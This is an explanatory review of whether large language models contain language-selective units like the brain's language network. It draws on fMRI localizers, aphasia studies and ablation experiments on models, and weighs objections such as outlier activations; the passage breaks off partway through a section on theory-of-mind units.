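# Language-selective units and emergent modularity in large language models

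## Language and reasoning in the brain, and units in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its designers give it no separate parts for grammar and reasoning; the same stack of near-identical layers processes everything. Specialized parts may still form during training, an outcome researchers call emergent modularity. One candidate is a set of language-selective units, the numbers inside a model that respond most strongly to ordinary sentences relative to strings of made-up words.

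The idea of language-selective units comes from neuroscience. In the adult human brain, one network of regions responds strongly to language and very little to arithmetic, logic or thinking about other people's minds. Researchers now ask whether language models have a similar division, and they test for it with methods borrowed from the brain studies, so their experiments are hard to understand without the human evidence.

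### How a functional localizer works

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, a sign of neural activity, in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. A functional localizer is a short test that finds the regions that respond more to one kind of input than to a matched control. *New Method for fMRI Investigations of Language* (Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues, 2010) introduced the localizer that most language researchers now use. Volunteers read sentences such as "the dog chased the cat all day long" and strings of pronounceable non-words such as "boker desh he the driles". Both make a reader look at letters and sound them out, but only the sentences have a meaning as a whole. Subtracting the response to non-words from the response to sentences therefore picks out tissue sensitive to word meanings and to how words combine.

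Sentences are more interesting than non-words, so a region might respond more to them just because the reader is paying more attention. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment in which people had to remember what they had read. Non-words are harder to remember, so people should have paid more attention to them, but the activations looked much the same as in the first experiment. A third experiment found the same difference between sentences and non-words when people listened instead of reading.

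The localizer identifies language regions separately in each person because their locations differ slightly between brains. When Fedorenko and colleagues aligned 25 brains to a common template, no voxel showed the effect in more than 18 people. Activation patterns from two halves of one person's scan correlated at 0.52 on average, while patterns from two different people correlated at 0.10. Averaging across brains therefore mixes language tissue from some people with non-language tissue from others. The localizer instead selects voxels within each individual, inside broad zones where most people show some response.

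Researchers then measure those voxels in scans not used to select them. Otherwise the result would be circular, since voxels picked for a large difference will show one partly by luck. In the 2010 study, 13 of 16 candidate regions passed this and similar checks, three of them narrowly.

*A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network* (Tuckute, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version that shows each word for a fifth of a second and selects the top 10% of voxels in each of five left-hemisphere zones. This rule would select voxels even in a brain with no language regions, so the selection alone isn't evidence that those regions exist. The evidence comes from how the selected voxels respond to new material. The same is true when researchers run a localizer on a language model.

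### Three networks

The language network lies in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind*, review evidence that it responds to speech, text and sign language, during both understanding and production. It responds at least twice as strongly to language as to any non-linguistic task in their comparison, including music and arithmetic. Researchers can also find much of the network without a localizer task. According to Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Potential language-specific brain network identified*, Cory Shain and Evelina Fedorenko recovered it from fluctuations in brain activity alone, even while people rested or listened to music.

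Each region of the brain's language network responds both to the meanings of single words and to the structure of sentences, so the network is not just for grammar. It responds no more to a connected passage than to a list of unrelated sentences. Following a story therefore depends on regions outside the network.

The multiple demand network covers frontal and parietal regions on both sides of the brain and responds more strongly as many kinds of task get harder. To find it, Tuckute and colleagues asked people to remember either eight or four locations on a small grid. Activity in the same people's language regions did not rise above its resting level in either condition.

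The theory of mind network responds when people think about what someone believes or wants. It is most prominent where the temporal and parietal lobes meet and along the midline. *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli* (Paunov et al., 2022) located it by comparing stories about false mental states with stories about false physical states. Both kinds of story make the reader keep track of something untrue, but only the first requires thinking about a mind.

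Understanding a worded sum and calculating it rely on different brain networks, as an example from the review by Fedorenko and colleagues shows. The multiple demand network responds both to the expression "601 – 3 + 2" and to the sentence "Subtract three from six hundred and one, then add two." The language network responds to the sentence but hardly at all to the symbols.

### Reasoning after the loss of language

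Brain scans show which regions are active during a task, but a region can be active without being needed. People with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, provide evidence about which regions are needed.

Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, tested two men with profound aphasia, S.A., aged 78, and G.S., aged 50. Both had extensive damage to the left frontal and temporal lobes and scored at or near chance on several grammar tests. They had marked trouble with sentences like "The diver splashed the dolphin", where only the grammar shows who splashed whom.

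In one reasoning task, the men saw an input list and an output list of digits and had to work out the rule connecting them, such as reversing the order or adding two to every number. They wrote their answers as digits, so they did not have to produce sentences. S.A. solved 19 of 25 rules and G.S. solved 39 of 40, and neither man's score differed significantly from those of 40 healthy people of similar age. On a standard test of finding the missing piece of a geometric pattern, they scored 25 and 26 out of 30, about two standard deviations above the average for their ages.

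The study tested only two patients, but its claim is about whether this kind of reasoning is possible without grammar. If the reasoning depended on the brain's system for grammar, these men should not have been able to do it. Comparing one person with a group could miss a mild deficit, however, and neither man did a purely deductive task, because the study's deductive task used sentences. The results also do not show whether children need language to learn to reason.

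In some larger groups of patients, however, those with worse language also tend to reason worse. Kean and colleagues reply that language regions lie next to regions for other kinds of thinking, so a stroke often damages both. This reply is plausible, and it explains why a patient who loses one ability but keeps the other is stronger evidence than a correlation.

The same researchers scanned 29 healthy adults. In the language network, sentences raised the signal 1.55 percentage points more than non-words did. Working out a digit rule raised it 0.26 points more than applying the rule did, a small but statistically reliable effect. Participants also read syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. The language network responded strongly to these, as expected for a reading task, but no more strongly to the logically harder ones than to the easier ones.

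The digit rules and the geometric patterns engaged the multiple demand network, but the harder syllogisms engaged other frontal and parietal areas instead. Reasoning seems to have no single location in the brain, so "the reasoning network" is a less well-defined idea than "the language network". There is no particular reason to expect reasoning to be more localized in a model.

### Double dissociation

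The aphasia cases show half of a double dissociation, in which damage to part A impairs task 1 and spares task 2, while damage to part B does the reverse. Suppose an intact system scores 90% on both a grammar test and a reasoning test, and researchers then damage one part at a time. The scores below are invented.

| | Grammar test | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to part A | 55% | 89% |
| Damage to part B | 88% | 52% |

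After damage to part B, the score on the reasoning test collapses while the score on the grammar test holds up. This rules out the possibility that the grammar test is just more fragile and that damage anywhere would lower its score first. Without this result, the scores after damage to part A would be weak evidence.

In the brain, the second half of the double dissociation comes from people with damage to the multiple demand network. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, this damage impairs planning, control and formal reasoning but not language. A double dissociation may not be enough to prove that two separate modules exist, and the question is harder to settle for models than it seems.

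### The hypothesis about language models

*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) applies this division to artificial systems by distinguishing formal from functional linguistic competence. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language. English speakers use it to recognize that "blick" could be a word but "bnick" could not, and that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are" even though the nearest noun is singular. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world. It draws on formal reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation, and social understanding.

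Besides grammar, formal competence includes knowing what words mean and how their meanings combine in a sentence, since the language network responds to both. General knowledge about the things that words refer to is part of functional competence.

They hypothesize that a model that uses language as people do would need to master both competences, and that this could require mechanisms for formal competence that are separate from its other mechanisms. Engineers can build this separation into the architecture, or it can emerge in training without anyone planning it. The brain is one successful system organized this way, but that doesn't show that every successful system must be.

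Mahowald and colleagues also judged that models at the time were nearly as good as people at formal competence in English but patchy at functional competence. That judgment is now out of date because models have become far better at reasoning. The hypothesis about mechanisms is not out of date in the same way, and better models make it easier to test. If researchers find no separation between formal and functional mechanisms in a model that reasons well, the separation is not necessary for reasoning well. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle point out the converse, that separation is not sufficient if a model already has it and still reasons badly.

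The premise about the brain is also disputed. Hanna and colleagues cite Murphy and Woolnough (2024), who object that the case for a separate language network relies too heavily on fMRI, and Forkel and Hagoort (2024), who question whether formal and functional language use should be separated at all.

### What a unit is

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand of them. This list, or vector, passes through a stack of blocks. Each block has two components. The attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward layer, also called the MLP (for multi-layer perceptron), then works on each token's vector separately. Each component adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a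 simple version of the block computes

x′ = x + attention(x, other tokens)

x″ = x′ + W_out · f(W_in · x′)

Here x is the vector entering the block and x″ is the vector leaving it. W_in and W_out are tables of weights that the model learns in training, and f is a simple function that acts on each number separately, for instance by turning negative numbers into zero. The numbers that f produces are the MLP neurons. There are usually several times as many neurons as numbers in x.

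A unit is one number in this activity, either a coordinate of the block's output x″ or an MLP neuron, depending on the study. A coordinate of x″ is a running total to which every earlier component may have contributed, so setting it to zero erases everything the model has added there so far. An MLP neuron belongs to a single layer, and setting it to zero removes only that neuron's contribution, which W_out spreads over many coordinates. Disabling 1% of the units is therefore a different operation in the two kinds of study, and their results are not directly comparable.

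### Three ways to disable a unit

Ablation means disabling chosen units to see what the model can no longer do. It is the counterpart of a brain lesion, with the advantage that researchers can control exactly where the damage occurs and can undo it.

The opening "The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are". A hypothetical unit averages 5.0 over ordinary text, with a value of 5.4 when the subject is plural and 4.6 when it is singular. Zero ablation sets the unit to 0. Mean ablation sets it to 5.0, which removes the information about whether the subject is singular or plural but keeps the unit at its normal level. Patching runs the model on a second input, "The key on the cabinet", and inserts the unit's value from that run, 4.6, into the first run. The unit now has its value for a singular subject, so if the model relies on it, the prediction should shift from "are" towards "is".

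Zeroing is the simplest of these and the hardest to interpret. In the example, a difference of 0.8 in the unit's value distinguishes singular from plural, but zeroing changes that value by 5.4. Later layers then receive a value unlike any they received in training, and the output may break down for reasons unrelated to plurals. As Hanna and colleagues explain, a drop in performance after zeroing could come from the importance of the unit or merely from this abnormal input. The problem may be worst for units that researchers chose because they respond strongly, since their usual values are especially far from zero.

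Mean ablation does less harm, but setting hundreds of units to their averages at once may still create a combination that no real text would produce. Patching largely avoids this problem because the inserted values come from a real input, but it tests a narrower question. For example, swapping "keys" for "key" tests whether a unit carries grammatical number, but doesn't test anything the two sentences have in common.

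All three methods have another limit, which Hanna and colleagues also stress. A failure after ablation can show that the model needs the ablated units for a task, but not that those units are enough to do the task or that researchers have found all the units involved.

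## Language-selective units found by contrasting sentences with non-words

The most direct way to look for a language network in a model is to use the test that identifies one in people. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied it to 18 language models of up to 13 billion parameters. They selected the units that most reliably respond more strongly to sentences than to non-words, then set those units to zero in ten of the models. All ten became worse at grammar tests, most of them drastically. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen units usually had little effect.

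AlKhamissi and colleagues took this as evidence that language models develop specialized language units, similar to the brain's language network. But the damage could have another explanation, and the study did not test whether the damaged models could still reason.

### How the localizer works on a model

The materials, taken from the brain studies, are 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words. A unit in this study is a coordinate of a transformer block's output. The researchers recorded each unit's value at the last token of every sentence and string.

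Language models process text as tokens, and a non-word usually splits into several. The researchers cut every item off after twelve tokens to keep the lengths similar. This removes little of a sentence but can remove a large part of a string of non-words, and the last token left may be a fragment from the middle of a non-word. A unit that only tracks whether the latest token is a whole word could then look language-selective. The human localizer doesn't have this problem because people in the scanner see each non-word whole.

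For each unit, a Welch's t-test then compares the two sets of values:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the unit's average magnitudes for sentences and for non-words. The standard deviations s₁ and s₂ measure how much the values vary from item to item, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of items, 240 each. Take an invented unit that averages 1.20 on sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.50, and 1.00 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.40:

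t = (1.20 − 1.00) / √(0.25/240 + 0.16/240) = 0.20 / 0.0413 ≈ 4.8

A t value of 4.8 would very rarely arise by chance in a single unit, but t measures the reliability of a difference rather than its size. This unit could count as language-selective even though it responds to non-words five-sixths as strongly as to sentences.

The test also ignores minus signs, so a value of −3 counts as 3. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) describe this step explicitly in their own use of the method, in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. Ignoring the sign means the localizer can miss informative units. A unit with a value of +1 for every sentence and −1 for every non-word would tell the two apart perfectly, but its t would be zero because both values have the same magnitude.

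The researchers ranked all the units by t and, in the main version, kept the top 1%. LLaMA-3-8B has 32 blocks with 4,096 coordinates each, or 131,072 units, so the top 1% is 1,310 units after rounding down. Across the ten models in the ablation experiments, the top 1% ranges from 368 units in Gemma-2B to 2,048 in LLaMA-2-13B.

These counts don't match the press account from EPFL, the Swiss university where most of the team works. In *A step towards understanding machine intelligence the human way* (2025), the lead author refers to "less than 100 neurons or so – about 1% of units". But 1% is at least 100 units in every model. The smallest ablation in the study, 0.125%, is fewer than 100 units only in Gemma-2B (46), GPT2-Large (57) and GPT2-XL (96).

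Even the correct counts can include the same coordinate more than once. Each block adds to the output of the block before it, so a coordinate that separates sentences from non-words after block 10 will often still do so after block 11, and the study counts it again as a new unit. The 1,310 units in LLaMA-3-8B may therefore involve far fewer distinct coordinates.

The selected units cluster in certain layers. Their distribution looks similar before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, so the selectivity mostly forms in the original training on text. AlKhamissi and colleagues also computed a selectivity index for each layer. They summed 1 − p, where p is the unit's p-value, over the units with a statistically reliable difference (p < 0.05), then divided by the number of units in the layer. Each unit in the sum adds between 0.95 and 1, so the index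 is roughly the share of the layer's units that prefer sentences.

Earlier comparisons of models with brains usually used the whole layer that best predicted the brain data. The localizer instead chooses units from all layers without using brain data, so a later match to the brain cannot be a by-product of the selection.

### What else the units respond to

As in the brain studies, the researchers then measured the selected units' responses to new items, including two kinds that the localizer had not used. Scrambled lists of real words have word meanings but no sentence structure. Jabberwocky sentences, named after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, keep the grammar but replace the content words with made-up ones, as in "after the bonter melivered the perlen".

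The brain's language network responds most to ordinary sentences, less to word lists and Jabberwocky, and least to scrambled non-words. The language-selective units showed a similar pattern on average across ten models, and randomly chosen units did not.

However, an average can hide differences between units. If half the selected units responded only to real words and the other half only to grammatical structure, the average could look the same as if every unit responded to both. Researchers have checked for such a split region by region in the brain, but the averaged profile for models doesn't show whether one exists.

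The units also responded less to arithmetic equations, C++ code and random strings of characters than to sentences with the same number of tokens. The results for equations and code are more informative than the contrast with non-words. Non-words are rare in the text that models learn from, so a unit might respond weakly to them only because they are unfamiliar. Equations and code are common in that text, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for a weak response to them.

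A unit that responds weakly to arithmetic problems may still be necessary for solving them. To find out, researchers would have to disable the language-selective units and then test the model's arithmetic, which this study did not do.

### Damage from zeroing the units

The ablation experiments used three benchmarks. SyntaxGym has 30 subtasks on sentence structure. BLiMP has 67 subtasks, each with 1,000 minimal pairs of one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence. The model passes an item if it assigns a higher probability to the acceptable sentence, so guessing would score 50%. GLUE has eight subtasks on broader understanding, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and the researchers gave the models two worked examples before each question.

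AlKhamissi and colleagues zeroed the top 0.125%, 0.25%, 0.5% or 1% of language-selective units. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of units drawn at random from the rest of the model, repeating the draw three times. The table gives the average accuracy of the ten models, calculated from the scores they list for each one.

| Units set to zero | SyntaxGym | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
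| None | 80.8% | 82.7% | 56.5% |
| Random 0.125% | 80.4% | 82.5% | 56.2% |
| Most selective 0.125% | 62.8% | 71.7% | 48.5% |
| Random 1% | 78.0% | 80.8% | 54.0% |
| Most selective 1% | 34.4% | 58.7% | 41.3% |

The paper measures the effect of the smallest ablation with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. Cohen's d was 0.8 for the language-selective units, which is conventionally considered large, and 0.1 for the random units.

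The averages obscure large differences between models. In Gemma-2B, zeroing 46 units cut the SyntaxGym score from 80% to 38% and took BLiMP from 81% most of the way to chance. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, zeroing the 163 most selective units left SyntaxGym at 80% and lowered BLiMP by about two points. Its SyntaxGym score fell substantially, to 54%, only when the full 1% of units was zeroed. So the claim that a tiny fraction of units is critical for language holds for some of these models but not all.

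Given the opening "The quick brown fox", every intact model continued with "jumps over the lazy dog". After losing the top 1% of units, Mistral-7B wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" and LLaMA-3.1-8B wrote "of An O of An O of". These models seem to have lost the ability to predict text at all, which would explain their low scores on a grammar test. A model that had lost only its grammar would probably still name the right things, but in the wrong order or with the wrong endings.

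Within GLUE, scores fell most on judging whether a sentence is acceptable English and whether a review is positive. They fell much less on deciding whether a passage answers a question and on a task about what a pronoun refers to. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the less affected tasks may rely on other units. This could be right, and would be interesting because those tasks need more than grammar. But five of the ten models averaged about 51% or less on GLUE before any damage, and a model's score can't fall much on a task it could barely do. The small drops would be stronger evidence for other units if they came only from models that did those tasks well before the damage.

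### Predicting brain activity

If the selected units do the same job as the brain's language network, their activity should predict that network's responses to new sentences well. The researchers tested this with brain recordings from five people reading 1,000 separate sentences and 15 people reading short passages, and compared the selected units with equal numbers of randomly chosen units.

The selected units did better only when the researchers used very few of them. With 0.03125% of a model's units (11 to 64, depending on the model), they had a clear advantage on both sets of recordings. On the passages, the advantage was no longer statistically reliable at 0.125%. On the separate sentences, it lasted up to 0.25% and was gone at 0.5%.

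This is probably because information about a sentence is spread widely through a model. A dozen random units may miss most of it, but several hundred will capture enough for a good prediction. The localizer finds a few informative units efficiently, which is some support for it, but this doesn't show that only those units carry the information. At 1%, where zeroing the selected units does the most harm, they predict brain activity no more reliably than random units do.

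### The outlier objection

Hanna and colleagues think the damage may have little to do with language. Transformers contain outlier units, whose values can be up to 20 times larger than those of other units in the same layer. Models depend on these units so heavily that storing their values less precisely can ruin performance. They argue that the localizer, which searches for large differences in activity, is likely to pick out outlier units because their values are so large, and that zeroing them then wrecks the model, whatever their function.

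The argument about selection is incomplete, because a t-test corrects for scale, so large values alone do not raise a unit's rank. If every value of the invented unit above were 20 times larger, the difference between its averages and the standard deviations would both be 20 times larger, and t would still be 4.8.

Ranking units by t does not exclude those with large activations, and the ranking does not reflect how much ablation will change a unit's value. Zeroing the original unit while the model reads a sentence changes its value by about 1.2, while zeroing the enlarged unit, which has the same t, changes it by about 24.

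Some outliers might even rank higher because they are so steady. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that the very few largest values inside models vary unusually little relative to their average. A steady unit needs only a slight difference between sentences and non-words to get a high t. If it averaged 20.1 on sentences and 20.0 on non-words, with standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.20, its t would again be 4.8, although the averages differ by only half a percent.

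*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that tokens with massive activations keep highly consistent internal patterns across very different inputs. Many of the units with these activations may therefore respond the same way to sentences and non-words.

Massive activations occur at particular tokens. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), for example, treats those on the starting token separately from those elsewhere. The localizer measures activations only at the last token. It could therefore select a unit for an ordinary difference there, even if that unit has a massive activation at the starting token. Zeroing the unit throughout the text would then also remove that massive activation, which the localizer never measured.

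Kryvosheieva and colleagues came closest to directly testing whether the method selects outliers. They used the same kind of t-test to find units that respond more to grammatical than to ungrammatical sentences, for 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. For each phenomenon, they split the sentence pairs in half and ran the localizer on each half. The two sets shared between 63% and 95% of their units.

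They then took only grammatical sentences, randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical", and repeated the procedure. If the test favoured outliers in general, the same outliers should have appeared in both halves even with meaningless labels. The overlap was 1.03%, close to the 1% expected by chance.

This is good evidence that the t-test does not select outliers automatically. It does not rule out that outliers respond differently to sentences and non-words, which differ far more than a grammatical sentence and its ungrammatical version do. Settling that would require checking how large the values of the units selected by the sentence contrast usually are. Repeating the random-label control would not be enough.

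The objection is stronger on its other point, the damage caused by removing the units. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* reports that zeroing a handful of these values makes a model's predictions of ordinary text collapse. Even if nearly all the selected units could be removed harmlessly, losing a few outliers among them could produce the kind of gibberish that AlKhamissi and colleagues observed.

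Results for individual models are mixed on whether the localizer selects critical outlier units. Gemma-2B collapsed after losing 46 units, as one would expect if they included such an outlier. Randomly ablating 1% of units also hurt this model far more than the others, lowering its SyntaxGym score from 80% to an average of 66% over three draws, perhaps because one draw included such a unit. But LLaMA-3.1-8B barely changed, when it should have collapsed too if the localizer always ranked outliers at the top.

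The results for LLaMA-2-13B are harder to interpret. The model's average score over the three collections of tests fell from 76% to 60% as the share of units ablated grew to 0.25%, then dropped to 35% at 0.5%. The larger set may have included a critical unit, or gradual damage may have passed a threshold.

Mean ablation would help to decide, because an outlier unit set to its own average would keep its usual large value. Any remaining damage would be much harder to explain by abnormal values.

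Kryvosheieva and colleagues used a different kind of mean ablation for their grammar units, setting every selected unit to a single average taken over all units in all layers. In most of their models this average is almost zero, so the procedure is nearly the same as zeroing the units, and the results of the two methods were almost perfectly correlated in five of the seven models.

Their results do show that the comparison with random units can depend heavily on the method. Zeroing the selected 1% lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on average, against 1.7 points for random units. With the single average, the drops were 7.9 points for the selected units and 5.8 for random ones. When they zeroed 5% of units, the drops were 15.2 and 12.7 points, so the choice of units hardly mattered at that size.

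Random units are a weak control for this question because outliers are rare and most random draws will miss them. A stronger control would compare the selected units with equally large units that do not prefer sentences. There seems to be no published test of this kind for the sentence contrast.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) added a control based on unit activity when they applied the method to mathematics and social reasoning in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. On one mathematics benchmark, zeroing the least activated units reduced performance more than zeroing the most activated ones. This result is a reason not to assume that the units a localizer ranks highest are the ones a task needs, although it comes from a test of mathematics rather than language.

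The method used to rank neurons can also affect findings about language. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) looked for neurons selective for particular languages. The asymmetry they had found between languages reversed when they ranked the neurons by a difference in activity instead of by their estimated effect on the output.

Selecting units by their estimated effect gives better support for the idea of specialized language units. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, chose MLP neurons this way and found that disabling the neurons for one language task lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks but by less than 0.5 points on reasoning tasks. The pattern was similar whether they used patching, mean ablation or zeroing, so zeroing neurons doesn't necessarily damage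 all of a model's abilities. But these are different neurons from the units that the sentence contrast finds, and they were chosen by a different method, so the result doesn't show that those units have the same selective effect.

Given this objection, the fact that zeroing these units ruins language doesn't show that they are a language network. But nobody has shown that outliers caused the damage, and the units' response profiles are evidence of selectivity that doesn't depend on zeroing anything.

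### Whether the damaged models could still reason

Even if the units do serve language, the ablations would not show that language is separate from reasoning, because the researchers gave these damaged models only language tests. In terms of a double dissociation, they damaged part A and measured task 1 but not task 2. The paper also describes separate localizers for reasoning and social inference, with mixed results, but those experiments disabled other units.

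AlKhamissi and colleagues concede that a model without its language-selective units cannot understand its input and so cannot do any task given in words, and that the separation seen in the brain "is not evident in LLMs". In the press account, Martin Schrimpf, one of the paper's senior authors, is more optimistic. He compares the damaged models to stroke patients who lose language but keep other abilities, and says that the rest of the model "could probably still work well", though he acknowledges that the team did not test this.

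The concession may be broader than necessary. AlKhamissi and colleagues explain the problem by saying that language models take only language as input. The men with profound aphasia described earlier could hardly follow a sentence, so researchers gave them lists of digits and asked for the rule. A language model can also continue a series of digit lists without being given any sentences.

It would be evidence of separation if a model still solved such problems without its language-selective units. Failure would be harder to interpret, since outlier damage would have the same effect. The experiment would be most useful with an ablation that keeps the units roughly at their normal values.

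## The same contrast method applied to reasoning and social inference

AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for counterparts of the multiple demand and theory of mind networks in language models, using the contrasts used to locate those networks in people. If models have these counterparts, disabling them should damage reasoning or social understanding but not grammar. The results are much weaker than those for language, and researchers disagree about why.

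### Two more localizers

The localizer for the multiple demand network compares hard problems with easy ones. For people, a hard sum might be 18 + 5 and an easy one 4 + 2. For the models, the researchers generated 100 hard problems with numbers between 100 and 200, such as "Solve 151 + 192?", and 100 easy ones with numbers from 1 to 20, such as "Solve 7 + 15?".

The theory of mind localizer compares ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs, maps or texts. In one false-belief story, the Garcia family leaves a game at 3–3 because they expect rain to stop it, and the game then ends 5–3. The model has to judge whether the family arrives home believing that the score is 5–3. In one comparison story, novels from the early 1900s describe a country's booming economy, which a plague then ruins. The model has to judge whether the novels show a wealthy country.

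As before, the units are coordinates of block outputs, and the researchers kept the 1% with the highest t values. They changed one step, averaging each unit's activity over all the tokens of an item instead of taking it at the last token.

Comparing hard with easy problems makes less sense for a transformer than for a brain, because brain regions can become more active for a harder sum, while a transformer does roughly the same amount of computation for every token. The example items also include the answer ("343"), so the model doesn't need to do the sum. A unit could be more active on the hard problems merely because it responds to three-digit numbers.

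### Selective effects in a few models

AlKhamissi and colleagues zeroed the selected units in ten instruction-tuned models. They tested mathematics with MATH, a set of 4,914 four-choice questions at five levels of difficulty, on which guessing would score 25%. The average of their per-model scores is 37.5% with no units zeroed, 34.3% with the selected units zeroed and 35.7% with random units zeroed.

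Three of the ten models showed the expected selective effect. It was clearest in Phi-3.5-Mini, which fell from 40% to 32% without the selected units but scored 42% without random ones. In Gemma-1.1-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, removing the selected units left scores about three points lower than removing random units did, though LLaMA-2-13B scored only 29% to begin with.

The researchers also expected the damage to grow with the difficulty of the questions, and they report this pattern in the same three models, but the models' scores hardly support it. Phi-3.5-Mini lost 14 points on the easiest questions and five on the hardest, although its score on the hardest started at only 32% and so had less room to fall. Gemma-1.1-7B lost roughly three to five points at every level. LLaMA-2-13B comes closest to the expected pattern, since it gained three points on the easiest questions and lost four to seven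 on the rest.

The two models that scored highest on MATH showed no selective effect. Qwen2.5-3B's score fell from 49% to 40% without the selected units and to 39% without randomly chosen units, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell two or three points in either case.

For theory of mind, the researchers used ToMi, a set of short stories in which someone moves an object. In 231 questions a character misses the move and so has a false belief about where the object is, while in another 389 the character sees the move and has a true belief. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. Four of the ten models showed the expected effect, and the scores suggest that these are the first four in the table. The last two models in the table are there for comparison.

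| Model | False belief, intact | False belief, selected units zeroed | False belief, random units zeroed | True belief, intact | True belief, selected units zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 81.0% | 64.5% | 76.6% | 75.3% | 75.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 79.2% | 64.1% | 69.6% | 65.8% | 62.0% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 63.6% | 49.4% | 59.9% | 68.4% | 69.9% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 78.8% | 62.8% | 72.9% | 65.6% | 66.1% |
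| Phi-3.5-Mini | 50.7% | 17.8% | 17.8% | 86.4% | 98.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.8% | 77.1% | 46.9% | 59.4% | 56.6% |

Phi-3.5-Mini's results show that a drop in accuracy on false-belief questions can be misleading. A model that always names the object's latest location will get the true-belief questions right and the false-belief questions wrong, without tracking anyone's beliefs. Phi-3.5-Mini moved towards this pattern after the ablation, and zeroing random units had almost the same effect.

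The results for the first four models are better evidence. Their true-belief scores had plenty of room to rise but barely changed, so a shift towards naming the latest location can't fully explain the drop in their false-belief scores. The models could also evidently still process the stories. Zeroing the selected 2% of units again lowered false-belief scores more than zeroing a random 2% in all four models.

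The statistics are less convincing than the individual scores. AlKhamissi and colleagues report reliable effects in a group of three models and a group of four, but they formed these groups from models that showed the effect. This is circular in the same way as testing a voxel on the data used to select it. In Qwen2.5-3B, ablating random units did far more damage than ablating the selected ones, which suggests that the results can vary a lot by chance.

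### A larger test with another control

Jamaa and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, tried the two localizers on 11 language models and five vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The models had 3 to 90 billion parameters. For each localizer, the researchers zeroed the top 1% of units, the bottom 1%, or a random 1%. They used 15 random draws per model instead of three.

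To test theory of mind, they also used stories with more complex plots (OpenToM) and conversations that characters join and leave (FanToM), along with the false-belief questions from ToMi. For reasoning, they added MATH and two sets of questions about images, MathVista and MMStar.

Zeroing the top units did not do reliably more harm than zeroing the control units on any of these tests. On MATH, zeroing the bottom units did more harm than zeroing either the top units or random units, and both differences were statistically reliable. Zeroing the top units from the arithmetic localizer also lowered scores on all three theory of mind tests more than zeroing the top units from the theory of mind localizer did. The result should have been the reverse if each localizer had found units specialized for its own domain.

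The bottom units in Jamaa and colleagues' MATH result are the ones with the lowest t values, and t can be negative. A unit with a t of −10 responds reliably more to easy sums than to hard ones, while a unit with no preference has a t near zero. The bottom units may therefore be as involved in arithmetic as the top units, which makes them a poor control. Jamaa and colleagues describe them as the least activated units, and this makes the result look stranger than it is.

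The two studies also conflict less than they seem to. Five models showed a selective effect on MATH or ToMi in the earlier study, and Jamaa and colleagues tested only two of them, Phi-3.5-Mini and LLaMA-3.1-8B. They tested for an effect across all the models at once, so they could easily have missed one that occurred in only a minority. They also required each model to write the letter of its answer, whereas the earlier study compared the probabilities of the possible answers. A damaged model might still give the right answer the highest probability but fail to produce a letter.

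### More stories, and a test of implied meaning

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, thought the theory of mind localizer needed more stories, so they used GPT-5 to write 1,400 new items modelled on material from brain studies. The items cover hidden beliefs, intentions in communication, economic games and moral responsibility.

Some of these comparisons are much more closely matched than the one between beliefs and photographs. In one item, Nora has 20 euros and means to offer Ben half, but a glitch records her offer as one euro, and Ben rejects it. The target question asks what Ben believes about the offer, while the control question asks how much money he will have. Both questions follow the same story, so the story's topic and wording can't explain a difference in activity.

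The researchers tested what they call the functional integration hypothesis, that models use the same mechanisms for theory of mind and for pragmatic reasoning. Pragmatic reasoning means working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words, as with irony. Across 48 models, average scores on the two kinds of task had a correlation of 0.68. After controlling for model size and training type, theory of mind scores also predicted pragmatic scores better than scores on two general language tests did.

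They then ran ablations on 20 models, using only tests of theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning on which the intact model beat chance. They measured units at the last token before the answer and zeroed at most 1% of them. As a control, they zeroed equally many units with t values close to zero, which avoids the problem with the bottom units in the previous study. However, they ranked units by the absolute value of t, so their "theory of mind" units can include units that respond less to questions about minds.

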